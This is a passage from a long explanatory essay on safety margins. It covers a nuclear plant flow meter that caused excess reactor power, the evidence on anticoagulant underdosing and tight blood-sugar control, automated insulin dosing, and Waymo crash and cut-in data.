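Plants usually do this with an ultrasonic flow meter. Older plants measure flow with a *venturi*, a narrow section of pipe where faster water causes a larger drop in pressure. Deposits build up in a venturi and can make it read high, so the plant runs below its limit and loses output. Ultrasonic meters, which clamp on to the pipe or sit inside it, do not foul this way.

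Byron and Braidwood, two Illinois stations with two reactors each, corrected their venturis with an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow to recover lost output. They had not asked for a higher limit. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), 17 of the 30 US reactors with this meter used it this way, and NRC staff had not specifically reviewed those installations. The other 13 used it for licensed power increases, which the staff reviewed.

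The Crossflow meter sends ultrasound across the pipe at two points a known distance apart. Swirls in the water alter the signal at the first point and then at the second, and the delay gives the speed of the flow. The meter's makers calculated that its error was no more than 0.69%, compared with 1.07% for the venturis. Exelon's *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (2003) shows that the owner assumed 1.0% in its own calculation, to be safe.

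At Byron 1 the new meter showed about 2.4% less water than the venturis did. Exelon trusted the new meter, and the operators raised the reactor's power to match.

### Four years of warning signs

Byron and Braidwood are nearly identical plants, but after the meters went in, Byron 1 produced about 13 megawatts more electricity than Braidwood 1. Later Byron 1's turbine valves were wide open at an indicated 98.3% of full power, so the turbine could take no more steam. In February 2002 an internal review found odd figures for fuel use, and Byron stopped using the corrections. It resumed using them after Exelon's fuel specialists decided the figures were within the predicted range. A month later the meter's vendor and Exelon engineers checked the pipes, cables and software and found everything installed as designed.

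In January 2003 the NRC asked for assurance that Byron 1 was within its limit. A chronology in NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007) shows that one of the agency's technical branches had already concluded that the meter was causing excess power. Exelon replied in February that the reactor was within its limit. Most of its evidence concerned whether the meter met its specification, and none came from measuring the flow by an independent method more accurate than either instrument.

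Engineers finally found the fault by putting another Crossflow meter on the pipe that feeds all four branch lines. At Byron 1 in August 2003, its reading differed from the sum of the four branch meters by 1.572%, well above the acceptable maximum of 0.70%. Pressure pulses in the branch pipes were adding noise to the ultrasound and making the branch meters read low. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) records first estimates that Byron 1 had run about 1.5% above its limit, Byron 2 about 0.6% and Braidwood 2 up to 0.8%.

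Those estimates assumed that the meter on the main pipe was right, and Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) describes its signal as free of noise. Exelon then had the flow measured by a completely different method, using a radioactive tracer in the water. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) reports that the tracer showed the meter on the main pipe was biased too and the old venturis had been accurate. The estimated worst-case excess rose to 2.62% at Byron 1 and 1.88% at Byron 2. The true error was therefore nearly four times the stated maximum, and the cautious allowance of 1.0% would have covered less than half of it.

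The check with a second copy of the same instrument had revealed the problem but substantially understated its size. At Braidwood 1, where the two sets of Crossflow readings agreed closely, Exelon at first kept the meters in use but later took them out of service too.

Exelon blamed "a lack of questioning attitude" and the failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have detected the noise. After the tracer test, it conceded that the noise was only part of the explanation.

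Nobody was hurt, and the accident analyses still met their safety criteria with the excess included. NRC says such overruns matter little because the analyses contain other cautious assumptions and leave room below the safety criteria. The reactors had also kept the 2% allowance. At a plant that had already used 1.5 percentage points of it to raise output, a 2.62% error would have put the reactor about 4.2% above its old limit, more than twice the original allowance.

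According to the NRC, the Crossflow meter had led six plants to run at excess power by 2007, including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland in 2005. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska received permission in January 2004 to raise its heat output from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant's owner gave up the increase that May, before using it, because the vendor warned that the meter might not be accurate enough.

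The NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses in September 2007. It objected first that the vendor assumed a laboratory calibration would hold inside a plant, where the pipes and the flow are different. It also criticised the treatment of noise and the lack of regular calibration in the plant against a national standard. NRC staff also wrote that the agency's own reviews in 2000 had not dealt adequately with the behaviour of the water.

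The failure of one meter did not end the practice of using better measurement to justify a smaller allowance. The NRC re-examined a rival ultrasonic meter, made by Caldon, and upheld it, finding a sound physical basis for its accuracy apart from a small point about replacement parts. Exelon later applied to raise the power of all four of its Byron and Braidwood reactors by 1.63%, this time with Caldon meters.

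### Comparing a system with something else

In both failures, the error was largely a bias. The Brussels doctors had reduced the day-to-day error in the prostate's position, and Crossflow's readings at Byron 1 were steady, with a correction that stayed within 0.2 percentage points after the 2001 power increase. Consistent results made both methods look more accurate than they were. A designer could make the same mistake by judging an AI system on how well its repeated estimates agree or how confident it is.

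One tracer test revealed what four years of reviews had missed, because the tracer did not share the meter's weakness and engineers used it in the actual pipes. Such a comparison can be small if a system's errors follow a bell curve. Thirty independent checks against an accurate measurement usually give the spread to within about a quarter of its true value, which is easily enough to tell 4 m from 8 m. They would also reveal a constant error of 5 m. But the checks have to take place in the conditions where the system will work, including the bad ones, and 30 checks reveal almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 10,000 trips.

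A system can also keep checking while it works. The MIRAGE scanner compared the prostate's position with the plan four times a second and stopped the beam when they differed too much, so the small margin did not have to cover large movements. A radiation beam is easy to stop, but a car at 108 km/h needs room to slow down if its distance estimate turns out to be wrong, so its margin must already include that room.

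## When cautious dosing protects patients and when it harms them

The *therapeutic window* of a drug is the range between the lowest dose that works well enough and the lowest dose that does unacceptable harm. Its limits differ between patients. Someone whose kidneys clear a drug slowly has more of it in the blood, so a tablet that is right for one person can be too strong for another. A doctor who is unsure where the window lies and chooses a low dose reduces the risk of harm from the drug but increases the risk that it won't work well enough.

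The doctor who starts a frail patient on half the usual dose largely avoids this problem, because the low dose is temporary and the patient's response shows when to increase it. That works for a blood pressure tablet, because anyone can measure blood pressure, but much less well for a drug that prevents a rare event, because a patient on too small a dose usually feels no different.

### Bleeds that doctors see and strokes that they don't

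Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm, lets blood clots form in the heart, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. Most of the evidence below concerns four newer anticoagulants: apixaban, dabigatran, edoxaban and rivaroxaban.

The Japanese trial ELDERCARE-AF compared a very low dose of edoxaban, 15 mg a day, with a placebo in people aged 80 or over whose doctors considered them unfit for standard treatment. *Pharmacokinetics of Edoxaban 15 mg in Very Elderly Patients* reports that 2.3% of those on the drug had a stroke or a similar blockage elsewhere each year, compared with 6.7% of those on the placebo. Major bleeding was more common on the drug, at 3.3% a year compared with 1.8%.

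For every 100 such patients treated for a year, the drug therefore prevents about four strokes and causes one or two major bleeds. Their doctor sees three bleeds and two strokes. She cannot tell which bleeds the drug caused or which patients would have had a stroke without it. By these figures, withholding the drug makes sense only if a major bleed is about three times as bad as a stroke, but a doctor judging from what she has seen could easily conclude that the drug does more harm than good.

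Yao, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Non–Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulant Dosing in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, suggest that this imbalance pushes doctors to prescribe low doses deliberately. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review, suggests that fear of bleeding may explain why older patients more often get the wrong dose. Prescribing records fit this explanation. Camm, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Receiving Nonrecommended Doses*, studied 10,426 patients on the newer anticoagulants in an international registry, of whom 23.2% received less than the recommended dose and 3.8% received more.

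Some low doses result from mistakes or local custom rather than fear of bleeding. The share of patients on too low a dose was below 20% in most of Europe and above 40% in India and China. Camm and colleagues point out that drug labels differ between countries and confuse prescribers, and that doctors in some Asian countries may follow Japanese dosing rules instead of their own country's.

### Low doses without the labelled reason

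The usual dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice a day. The American label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dl or more, which indicates weak kidneys. Researchers call it *underdosing* when a doctor halves the dose for anyone else. Unlike a driver who leaves a longer gap, this doctor is departing from the written rule instead of adding to it, although doctors may generally do so when they see a reason to.

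Yao and colleagues looked for the consequences in American insurance claims linked to laboratory results. They found 14,865 patients who started apixaban, dabigatran or rivaroxaban between 2010 and 2015. Of the 13,392 who had no kidney-related reason for a lower dose, 13.3% received one anyway. The researchers matched those on the lower dose with patients on the standard dose who were similar in 50 respects, including age, other illnesses and other medicines.

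Patients taking a reduced dose of apixaban had 2.57 strokes per 100 patients a year, nearly five times the rate of 0.54 on the standard dose. Major bleeding was no rarer on the reduced dose, at 6.01 compared with 4.64, so on these figures the caution harmed patients and had no benefit.

But the stroke result is based on six strokes in one group and one in the other, over a typical follow-up of four months. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients by weighting instead of matching, the increase was no longer statistically significant. They found no increase for dabigatran or rivaroxaban. They tested two outcomes for each of three drugs, and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual significance threshold. The database also lacked patients' body weights, so the researchers counted some light patients over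 80 as underdosed when their dose was correct. Yao and colleagues say that other studies need to confirm the findings.

They also studied the opposite error. Of the 1,473 patients who needed a lower dose because of their kidney function, 43.0% received the standard one. These patients had about twice as much major bleeding as similar patients on the reduced dose (11.29 compared with 5.06 per 100 patients a year) and no fewer strokes. *Associations of apixaban dose with safety and effectiveness outcomes*, a summary from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, reports a similar result in severe kidney disease. Patients on 5 mg had 63% more bleeding than those on 2.5 mg, with no difference in strokes or deaths. Software that only applied the kidney criteria correctly might therefore prevent many bleeds without any decision about safety margins.

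Whether a low dose counts as extra caution can depend on the country. The British label recommends 2.5 mg for patients with severe kidney disease, whatever their age and weight. A British doctor who prescribes that dose to a heavy 70-year-old with the disease is following the rule, while an American doctor who does the same is underdosing by the three criteria above.

### Larger studies and the problem of frailty

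Later studies covered more patients. Camm and colleagues followed their patients for two years, with funding from Bayer, which sells rivaroxaban. *Safety of off-label dose reduction of non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants* (2022) used British medical records. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion*, followed 1,944 Korean patients who met exactly one of the three criteria for a lower apixaban dose. Doctors had given about half of them the lower dose anyway. Gouda, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Patterns and Appropriateness of Apixaban Dosing in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, used American health records for 45,947 people on apixaban. Of those on the reduced dose, 61% did not meet the criteria for it.

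The table compares underdosed patients with patients who were correctly on the full dose, after each team's adjustments. A ratio of 1.25 means the event was 25% more frequent in the underdosed group. If the range in brackets includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference.

| Study | Underdosed patients | Stroke | Major bleeding | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, apixaban only | 550 | 4.87 (1.30–18.26) | 1.29 (0.48–3.42) | No figure |
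| Camm and colleagues | 2,423 | 0.92 (0.62–1.37) | 0.50 (0.28–0.88) | 1.25 (1.04–1.50) |
| *Safety of off-label dose reduction of non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants* | 2,466 | 0.95 (0.57–1.60) | 0.88 (0.57–1.35) | 1.34 (1.12–1.61) |
| Lee and colleagues | 997 | 0.67 (0.28–1.59) | 1.38 (0.44–4.35) | 2.63 (0.93–7.45) |
| Gouda and colleagues | About 4,300 | 1.05 (0.90–1.23) | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) | 1.77 (1.66–1.88) |

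None of the four later studies found a clear increase in strokes. The Korean study had only 15 strokes, so it could have missed a large effect, but the American study was large enough to make an increase above about 23% unlikely. Puzzlingly, underdosed patients still died more often in all four studies, though chance could explain the difference in the Korean one.

A low dose of an anticoagulant would probably kill mainly by letting clots form, so it is hard to see how it could raise deaths by 77% while raising strokes by only 5%. The likelier explanation is that doctors give low doses to frail patients, who die more often whatever dose they take. In the British study, the median age was 80 in the underdosed group and 72 in the other. Underdosed patients died 2.7 times as often before adjustment. Adjusting for recorded differences between the groups reduced this ratio to 1.34, but doctors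 rarely record how unsteady, thin or forgetful a patient looks. In the international registry, most of the extra deaths were from heart failure and heart attacks, and strokes caused 3.1% of deaths in both groups. Clots can cause heart attacks, so low doses might still account for some of the extra deaths.

Frailty also distorts the bleeding figures, hiding a benefit of the low dose. If doctors choose the low dose for patients they expect to bleed, those patients should bleed more than others. If they bleed equally often, the low dose may have reduced their bleeding. Yao and colleagues' finding that underdosed patients bled no less is therefore weaker evidence against caution than it seems.

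Reviews that pool many such studies differ on how many more strokes occur with underdosing. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of non‐recommended doses versus recommended doses of direct oral anticoagulants*, combined 11 studies and found 29% more strokes. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* cites a pooled analysis of 17 studies that found 17% more, which was only just statistically significant. The same analysis found 27% more bleeding inside the skull among underdosed patients. Since a lower dose of anticoagulant should not cause more bleeding, this suggests the underdosed patients were frailer to begin with, which makes the stroke figure doubtful too.

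*Clinical consequences of off-label reduced dosing of non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants* (2023) pooled seven studies with 80,725 patients and found 4% more strokes with reduced doses, with a range from 17% fewer to 29% more. It also estimated that a further study in a new setting might find between 40% fewer strokes and 79% more. The pooled result does not support the fivefold increase reported in 2017, but a modest increase remains possible. More studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle this because they all share the problem of frailty.

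### What happened when chance decided the dose

A randomised trial removes the problem, because doctors do not choose who gets the low dose. ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48 randomly assigned 21,105 patients to warfarin, an older anticoagulant, or to edoxaban at either 60 mg or 30 mg a day. Both edoxaban regimens halved the dose for patients who had weak kidneys, had a low body weight or took certain other medicines.

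Across the whole trial, the lower regimen led to 41% more ischaemic strokes (those caused by clots) than warfarin did, but fewer major bleeds and fewer deaths. Regulators rejected it because of the strokes, although anyone who counted only deaths would have preferred it. Giving everyone the cautious dose therefore meant fewer bleeds but more strokes, and whether that was a good exchange depends on how much worse a stroke is than a bleed.

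*Dose Reduction of Edoxaban in Patients 80 Years and Older* (Zimerman, Braunwald and colleagues, 2024) found a different result in the oldest patients. It looked at the 1,138 trial patients who were at least 80, took edoxaban and met none of the criteria for a lower dose. Those on 60 mg had 57% more major bleeding than those on 30 mg, and more than twice as much bleeding from the stomach and gut. Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups.

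Blood samples suggest a reason. Just before the next daily dose, patients under 80 on 60 mg had a median of 34.6 nanograms of edoxaban per millilitre of blood. Patients over 80 had 46.6 on the same dose, about a third more than the younger patients, and 25.4 on 30 mg, about a quarter less than the younger patients. Older people's blood also responded more strongly to the drug, so an 82-year-old on 30 mg and a 67-year-old on 60 mg had the same predicted activity of the clotting protein that edoxaban blocks. Old age acts much like a larger dose of edoxaban, but the trial's criteria for reducing the dose did not include age.

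The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial had ended and did not correct for testing many outcomes, and two of them worked for the company that makes edoxaban. With 1,138 patients, they could also have missed a moderate increase in strokes. Still, the analysis is the best evidence here that doctors who underdosed very old patients were responding to something real that the written criteria left out.

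Software that applied those criteria exactly would give the full dose to an 85-year-old with healthy kidneys, who may be better off with half. Software that imitated doctors would give her the lower dose, but it would also give it to many younger patients whose doctors were merely nervous. Sorting the reductions by whether there is a measured reason for them would keep the lower dose for the very old and drop it for the others. That seems right for edoxaban, but it would take a trial to show that the same age limit suits the other three drugs.

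### Blood sugar in intensive care

Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can cause seizures or brain damage within hours. A sedated patient cannot report feeling faint, so staff may notice too late. Severe illness raises blood sugar, and until about 2000 many intensive care doctors regarded this as a normal response to stress and gave insulin only when the level was very high. They left a wide margin against low blood sugar, but hardly anyone had measured the effects of the high blood sugar.

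Greet van den Berghe and colleagues tested this caution in a trial at a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, published in 2001. They randomly assigned 1,548 patients to usual care or tight control. In usual care, nurses started insulin when blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dl and then aimed for 180 to 200. In tight control, they aimed for 80 to 110, the normal fasting range for a healthy person. Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% with usual care to 4.6% with tight control. Severe low blood sugar, 40 mg/dl or less, rose from about 1% of patients to 5%, but the benefit seemed far larger than that risk, and many hospitals adopted tight control.

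NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, was about four times as large and took place in many hospitals, mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. It compared a blood sugar target of 81 to 108 mg/dl with a target of 180 or less in 6,104 patients. This time tight control did harm. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe low blood sugar affected 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others.

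Severe lows don't easily explain the deaths under tight control in NICE-SUGAR, because they were nearly as common under tight control in Leuven, where fewer patients died. The Leuven control group had a target of at least 180, whereas the NICE-SUGAR control group had a ceiling of 180, so tight control had less high sugar left to prevent in NICE-SUGAR. Leuven's patients also received a lot of sugar through a drip soon after admission, which may have made insulin more useful to them. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the published plan for a later trial called TGC-fast, says it remained unclear whether tight control would be safe and effective without early feeding through a drip and with an accurate method of setting doses.

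By then Leuven had such a method, a computer algorithm called LOGIC-Insulin that recommends to the nurse an insulin dose and a time for the next blood sugar measurement. It uses a mathematical model of how the body handles sugar, so it is closer to conventional control engineering than to recent AI. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* describes a trial of 1,550 patients in which either the algorithm or trained nurses guided insulin dosing, with the same target range for both groups in each hospital. On an index that goes up for readings outside the range, the median score was 10.8 for the algorithm's patients and 17.1 for the nurses' patients.

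The algorithm also left a slightly smaller margin above dangerously low blood sugar. Its patients averaged 111 mg/dl, compared with 119 for the nurses' patients, but severe lows were no more common, occurring in about 1% of patients in each group.

The margin formula from the earlier sections shows how this is possible. Suppose a nurse's results have a spread of 25 mg/dl around the target, and an algorithm's have a spread of 15. To let only one reading in a hundred fall below 70, the nurse has to aim for about 128, while the algorithm can aim for 105. The 23 mg/dl difference is freed margin. The formula does not determine whether a patient is better off at 105 than at 128.

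TGC-fast, published in 2023, tested this in 9,230 patients, none of whom received early feeding through a drip. One group had a target of 80 to 110 mg/dl, with doses guided by LOGIC-Insulin. The other received insulin only above 215 mg/dl. The algorithm worked as intended. Median morning blood sugar was 107 mg/dl in the tight group and 140 in the other, and severe lows affected only 1.0% and 0.7% of patients, respectively. But the two groups needed intensive care for equally long, which was the trial's main outcome, and 10.5% of the tight group and 10.1% of the other had died after 90 days.

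People who argue for recalculation tend to conflate whether a system can safely hold a narrower range with whether that range helps patients. By 2023, these trials had shown that a system could safely hold blood sugar in a narrower range with insulin in intensive care, but that doing so did not help patients, at least for the main outcome and without early drip feeding. The high sugar that doctors had tolerated did much less harm than the Leuven results suggested, so using the freed margin brought little benefit.

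### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin, can use *automated insulin delivery*. A sensor under the skin estimates their blood sugar every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, so a lower average has a proven benefit for them.

The maker decides which glucose targets the software will accept, and the patient and doctor choose among them. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G offers 100, 110 and 120 mg/dl, while the Omnipod 5 allows targets from 110 to 150. The software also limits doses. Tandem's Control-IQ can give an automatic correction when it predicts high sugar, but no more than once an hour, and it delivers only 60% of the dose it calculates. Engineers deliberately left the other 40% as a margin. Injected insulin keeps working for hours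 and can't be removed, so if a pump gives too much, all it can do is stop delivering more until the insulin wears off. Giving part of the dose and then checking again automates the practice of starting with a low dose.

Doctors recommend tighter blood sugar control during pregnancy because high sugar can harm the baby. AiDAPT, a British trial published in 2023, gave 124 pregnant women with type 1 diabetes either automated insulin delivery or their usual insulin treatment. The automated system's target was about 100 mg/dl at first and 80 to 90 later in pregnancy. Women using it spent 68% of the time between 63 and 140 mg/dl, compared with 56% in the other group, and no more time below that range. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier. Because it changed both the target and the delivery method, it shows that a system can work safely at a low target but not how much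 the low target contributed to the results.

### When AI chooses the dose

Some of the first randomised tests of AI dosing have also involved insulin. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, assigned 149 hospital patients in China to doses from an AI system or from physicians. Blood sugar was in the target range for 76% of the time with the AI and 74% with the physicians, which met the trial's goal of showing that the AI was not worse. The trial is weak evidence on safety margins, because we can't tell from similar time in range whether the AI or the physicians were more cautious, and 149 patients are too few to compare rates of severe low blood sugar, which is rare.

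Other research shows more clearly how a learned rule can be bolder than doctors, but its evidence about patient outcomes is weaker. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning, or learning from a score, to decide when to add vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure had collapsed because of an infection. Doctors usually start with another drug, norepinephrine, and often hold vasopressin back until the norepinephrine dose is high. The learned rule would have added vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors added it in 31%. It would also have added vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a little over half the dose at which doctors added it.

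Giving a second drug earlier can mean giving less of the first, so "bolder" is not quite the right word for this. A system that is more cautious about one drug may have to be less cautious about another. A designer would miss that by asking only whether the AI gives more or less than a doctor does.

Patients whose treatment happened to match the rule died less often in hospital. But the AI treated nobody in this study. The researchers compared past patients whose doctors had acted as the rule would have with those whose doctors had not, and the doctors had reasons for their choices. The studies of underdosing have the same weakness, and the difference in deaths in those studies probably came largely from which patients received the low dose. The doctors' delay can't be treated as excess caution unless a randomised trial shows that starting earlier saves lives.

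## Following distance, crashes and the response of other drivers

The gap in front of a car matters to drivers who want to merge into it and to the driver behind, whereas a drug dose mainly affects the patient who takes it. If the gap served only the car that keeps it, designers could shorten it as soon as the car reacted faster than a person, but a calculation about one car omits any use other drivers make of the gap.

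Driverless taxis now provide direct evidence about AI on this point. Most of it comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and operates in several American cities.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places and years. It was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. Companies must report even minor crashes of automated cars to the federal government, while people often don't report a scraped bumper, so a raw count would make the automated cars look worse than they are.

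The researchers therefore read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation switched on met that standard. Waymo cars had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. Mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

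TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles for 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often.

People can disagree about which crashes a reasonable person would report, but the coders would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result, because Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes, instead of 64, to match the human rate. Chance is a larger source of doubt. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%. People also fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human rate look too low, so in this respect the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

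TechSpot points out that the human average includes tired, distracted and impaired drivers, so an attentive driver would be a tougher standard. It also reports that Waymos had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where Waymos had driven few miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

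None of this shows how much the cars' following distance contributed. Longer gaps would make a car less likely to hit the one in front, but so would faster reactions, sensors that cover every direction and a driver that never uses a phone. When Althoff and Lösch replayed recorded traffic, faster reactions alone removed 94% of the unsafe gaps on one of the two roads. Unsafe gaps are not crashes, but rear-end crashes could fall by 91% without unusually long gaps. The 91% figure must also be based on very few crashes. Even if human drivers had hit the car in front in a third of their crashes, Waymo's cars would have done so only about six times in 50 million miles.

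Leaving a larger gap in front of a car can also make it less likely to be hit from behind, because it can brake more gently. If a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has 19 m in which to stop for an obstacle, it must brake at 6 m/s² and stops in two and a half seconds. With 38 m, it can brake half as hard and take five seconds, which gives the driver behind much more time to react. This may partly explain why other drivers hit Waymos from behind less often. However, that reduction was smaller than the reduction in crashes overall, so hits from behind make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Perhaps a car has less influence over the driver behind than over its own movements, or perhaps Waymos sometimes braked when people did not expect it; the crash rates fit both explanations.

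### A long gap and poor driving

Autoware.Universe, the open-source system that stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind a lead vehicle, shows that a long gap can be a poor guide to the rest of a car's driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports University of Michigan tests of the system on 14 basic driving skills in simulation. Autoware passed the car-following test, and when the lead vehicle stopped, it always stopped more than 7 m behind, although 1 to 3 m is normal.

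It failed eight of the other tests. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a marked crossing, it hit them in 79% of runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it collided in 71% of runs and never steered aside. On longer drives through a simulated town it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

The researchers gave the software the true position of every other road user, so these failures came from its decisions rather than from errors in detecting traffic. On roundabouts, it had the right of way and did not slow down for a driver who was pushing in until that driver was already in its path. In tests where another car cut in, it braked at about 2 m/s² almost every time, whether the situation required 0.1 m/s² or 4.9 m/s².

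A long following gap can hide that last fault, because gentle braking is enough when there is plenty of room. An inspector who judged the system by its distance from the car ahead would have thought it very careful. Autoware is a research platform, and the researchers accept that it may not match commercial systems like Waymo's. Still, the result is a reason not to treat wide margins as a substitute for testing. A system with these faults needs all the room it has, so the result is not a reason to shorten the gap.

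### When other cars pull in

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied how much room drivers leave when they pull in front of a Waymo. They used 25,906 recordings that Waymo has released to researchers, each covering about nine seconds of the traffic around a Waymo as tracked by its sensors. Their software found 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of another human driver.

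When a car moved in ahead of another, the median gap between its rear bumper and the car behind was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo and 9.57 m in front of a human driver. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases at similar speeds. People left gaps under 10 m more often in front of Waymos than in front of human drivers (68% compared with 52%), but left gaps under 5 m less often (9.1% compared with 14.4%).

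A gap that is too short for a person may be enough for a machine. Judging by the median speeds, the Waymos travelled at about 45 km/h and the human drivers at about 34. With the braking figures from the earlier worked example, a machine that responds in 0.3 seconds needs about 7 m at 45 km/h, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 16 m at 34 km/h. If Waymos respond that fast, the typical cut-in left them just enough room but the human drivers far too little. A supporter of recalculation could take this as evidence that cut-ins do little harm to a fast-reacting car.

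The paper interprets the data less favourably. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers pulling in front of Waymos were going faster, relative to the car behind, than those pulling in front of people. They take this as support for the idea that drivers exploit a car they expect to give way. But in 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the paper could not calculate a time to collision because the gap was not closing. A car that pulls in faster than the one behind is moving away from it, which makes a short gap less dangerous. (One sentence in the paper has the speeds the other way round, but the example it replays fits this reading.)

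The measurements need some caution. The median for the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m, larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the distance at one moment in it, so the two figures probably use different points on the cars. Both measures show less room in front of Waymos, but the difference is 2 m on one and only 1.1 m on the other.

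Drivers may also accept shorter gaps because they trust the Waymo to brake smoothly, in which case they have judged the risk correctly. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's longer following distance may itself create the space that people move into. The recordings are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what drivers were thinking.

The paper recommends that automated cars add at least 2 m to their safety buffer where cars in the next lane might pull in. That would help if drivers cut in at the same rate whatever gap the car leaves. If a longer gap attracts more of them, they would take up some of the extra room, and the car would have a shortened gap more often. The study cannot show how often this happens. It found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human drivers as in front of Waymos, but each recording contained one Waymo and usually many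 human drivers.

Cut-ins delay a car less than impatient drivers may think. A car that restores its headway after a cut-in arrives later by roughly the headway that the new car keeps. Michigan drivers average 1.42 seconds on highways, and at that headway 20 cut-ins would delay the car by less than half a minute. The cars behind lose the same time, but in dense traffic before a busy junction, the gap lets other drivers reach the lane they need.

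Drivers used the space in front of Waymos 706 times in about 65 hours of recordings, which is the clearest evidence that the gap is a shared margin. How large the gap should be is a separate question that depends on how much room a merging driver needs and how much the car behind needs after the merge.

### Drivers behind an automated car

The way an automated car drives may also affect how closely other people follow it. Several studies have found that people leave less room behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. Researchers have often concluded from this that people behave differently around automation.

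A field test in the Netherlands, reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, supports this conclusion. Eighteen people drove their own cars near an ordinary car and near one that only appeared to drive itself. They accepted shorter gaps in front of the supposedly automated car as it approached, and kept a shorter headway after overtaking it, than they did with the ordinary car. When the researchers told them good things about how the automated car behaved, they came closer to it than to the ordinary car. Drivers' beliefs about the car therefore seem to have affected how they drove around it, although the sample was small and the setting was controlled.

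Recordings from ordinary traffic are harder to interpret. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, tested three other explanations for the shorter headways, using data from automated cars operated by the ride-hailing company Lyft:

- The recordings may have caught people in different driving situations behind automated cars than behind human drivers.
- Automated cars may vary less in how they drive than people do.
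- Automated cars may have a different driving style, whoever is behind them.

They divided the data into comparable groups and ran simulations, and found that all three contributed.

Differences in the mix of roads can make it look as if drivers follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In Michigan, the average headway was 1.42 seconds on highways and 2.07 on local roads. If 70% of the recordings behind automated cars came from highways, but only 30% of those behind human drivers did, the average headway would be 1.62 seconds behind automated cars and 1.88 behind human drivers, even if no driver treated the two differently.

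In the other two explanations, drivers really do change their following distance, but not necessarily recklessly. If the car ahead accelerates and brakes steadily, the driver behind has less uncertainty to allow for and can reasonably move closer. Jiao and colleagues conclude that steady, consistent driving is important for achieving reliably shorter headways. This supports making automated cars drive smoothly more than it supports having them keep any particular gap to the car in front.

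The driver behind an automated car may still misjudge an emergency, because she has often seen the car brake gently and has probably never seen it brake as hard as it can. If it brakes harder than a human driver would, as some engineers expect, she needs a longer gap than usual. An automated car that shortened the gap to the car ahead would have to brake hard more often, so drivers who had moved closer behind it would lose some of the warning they relied on.

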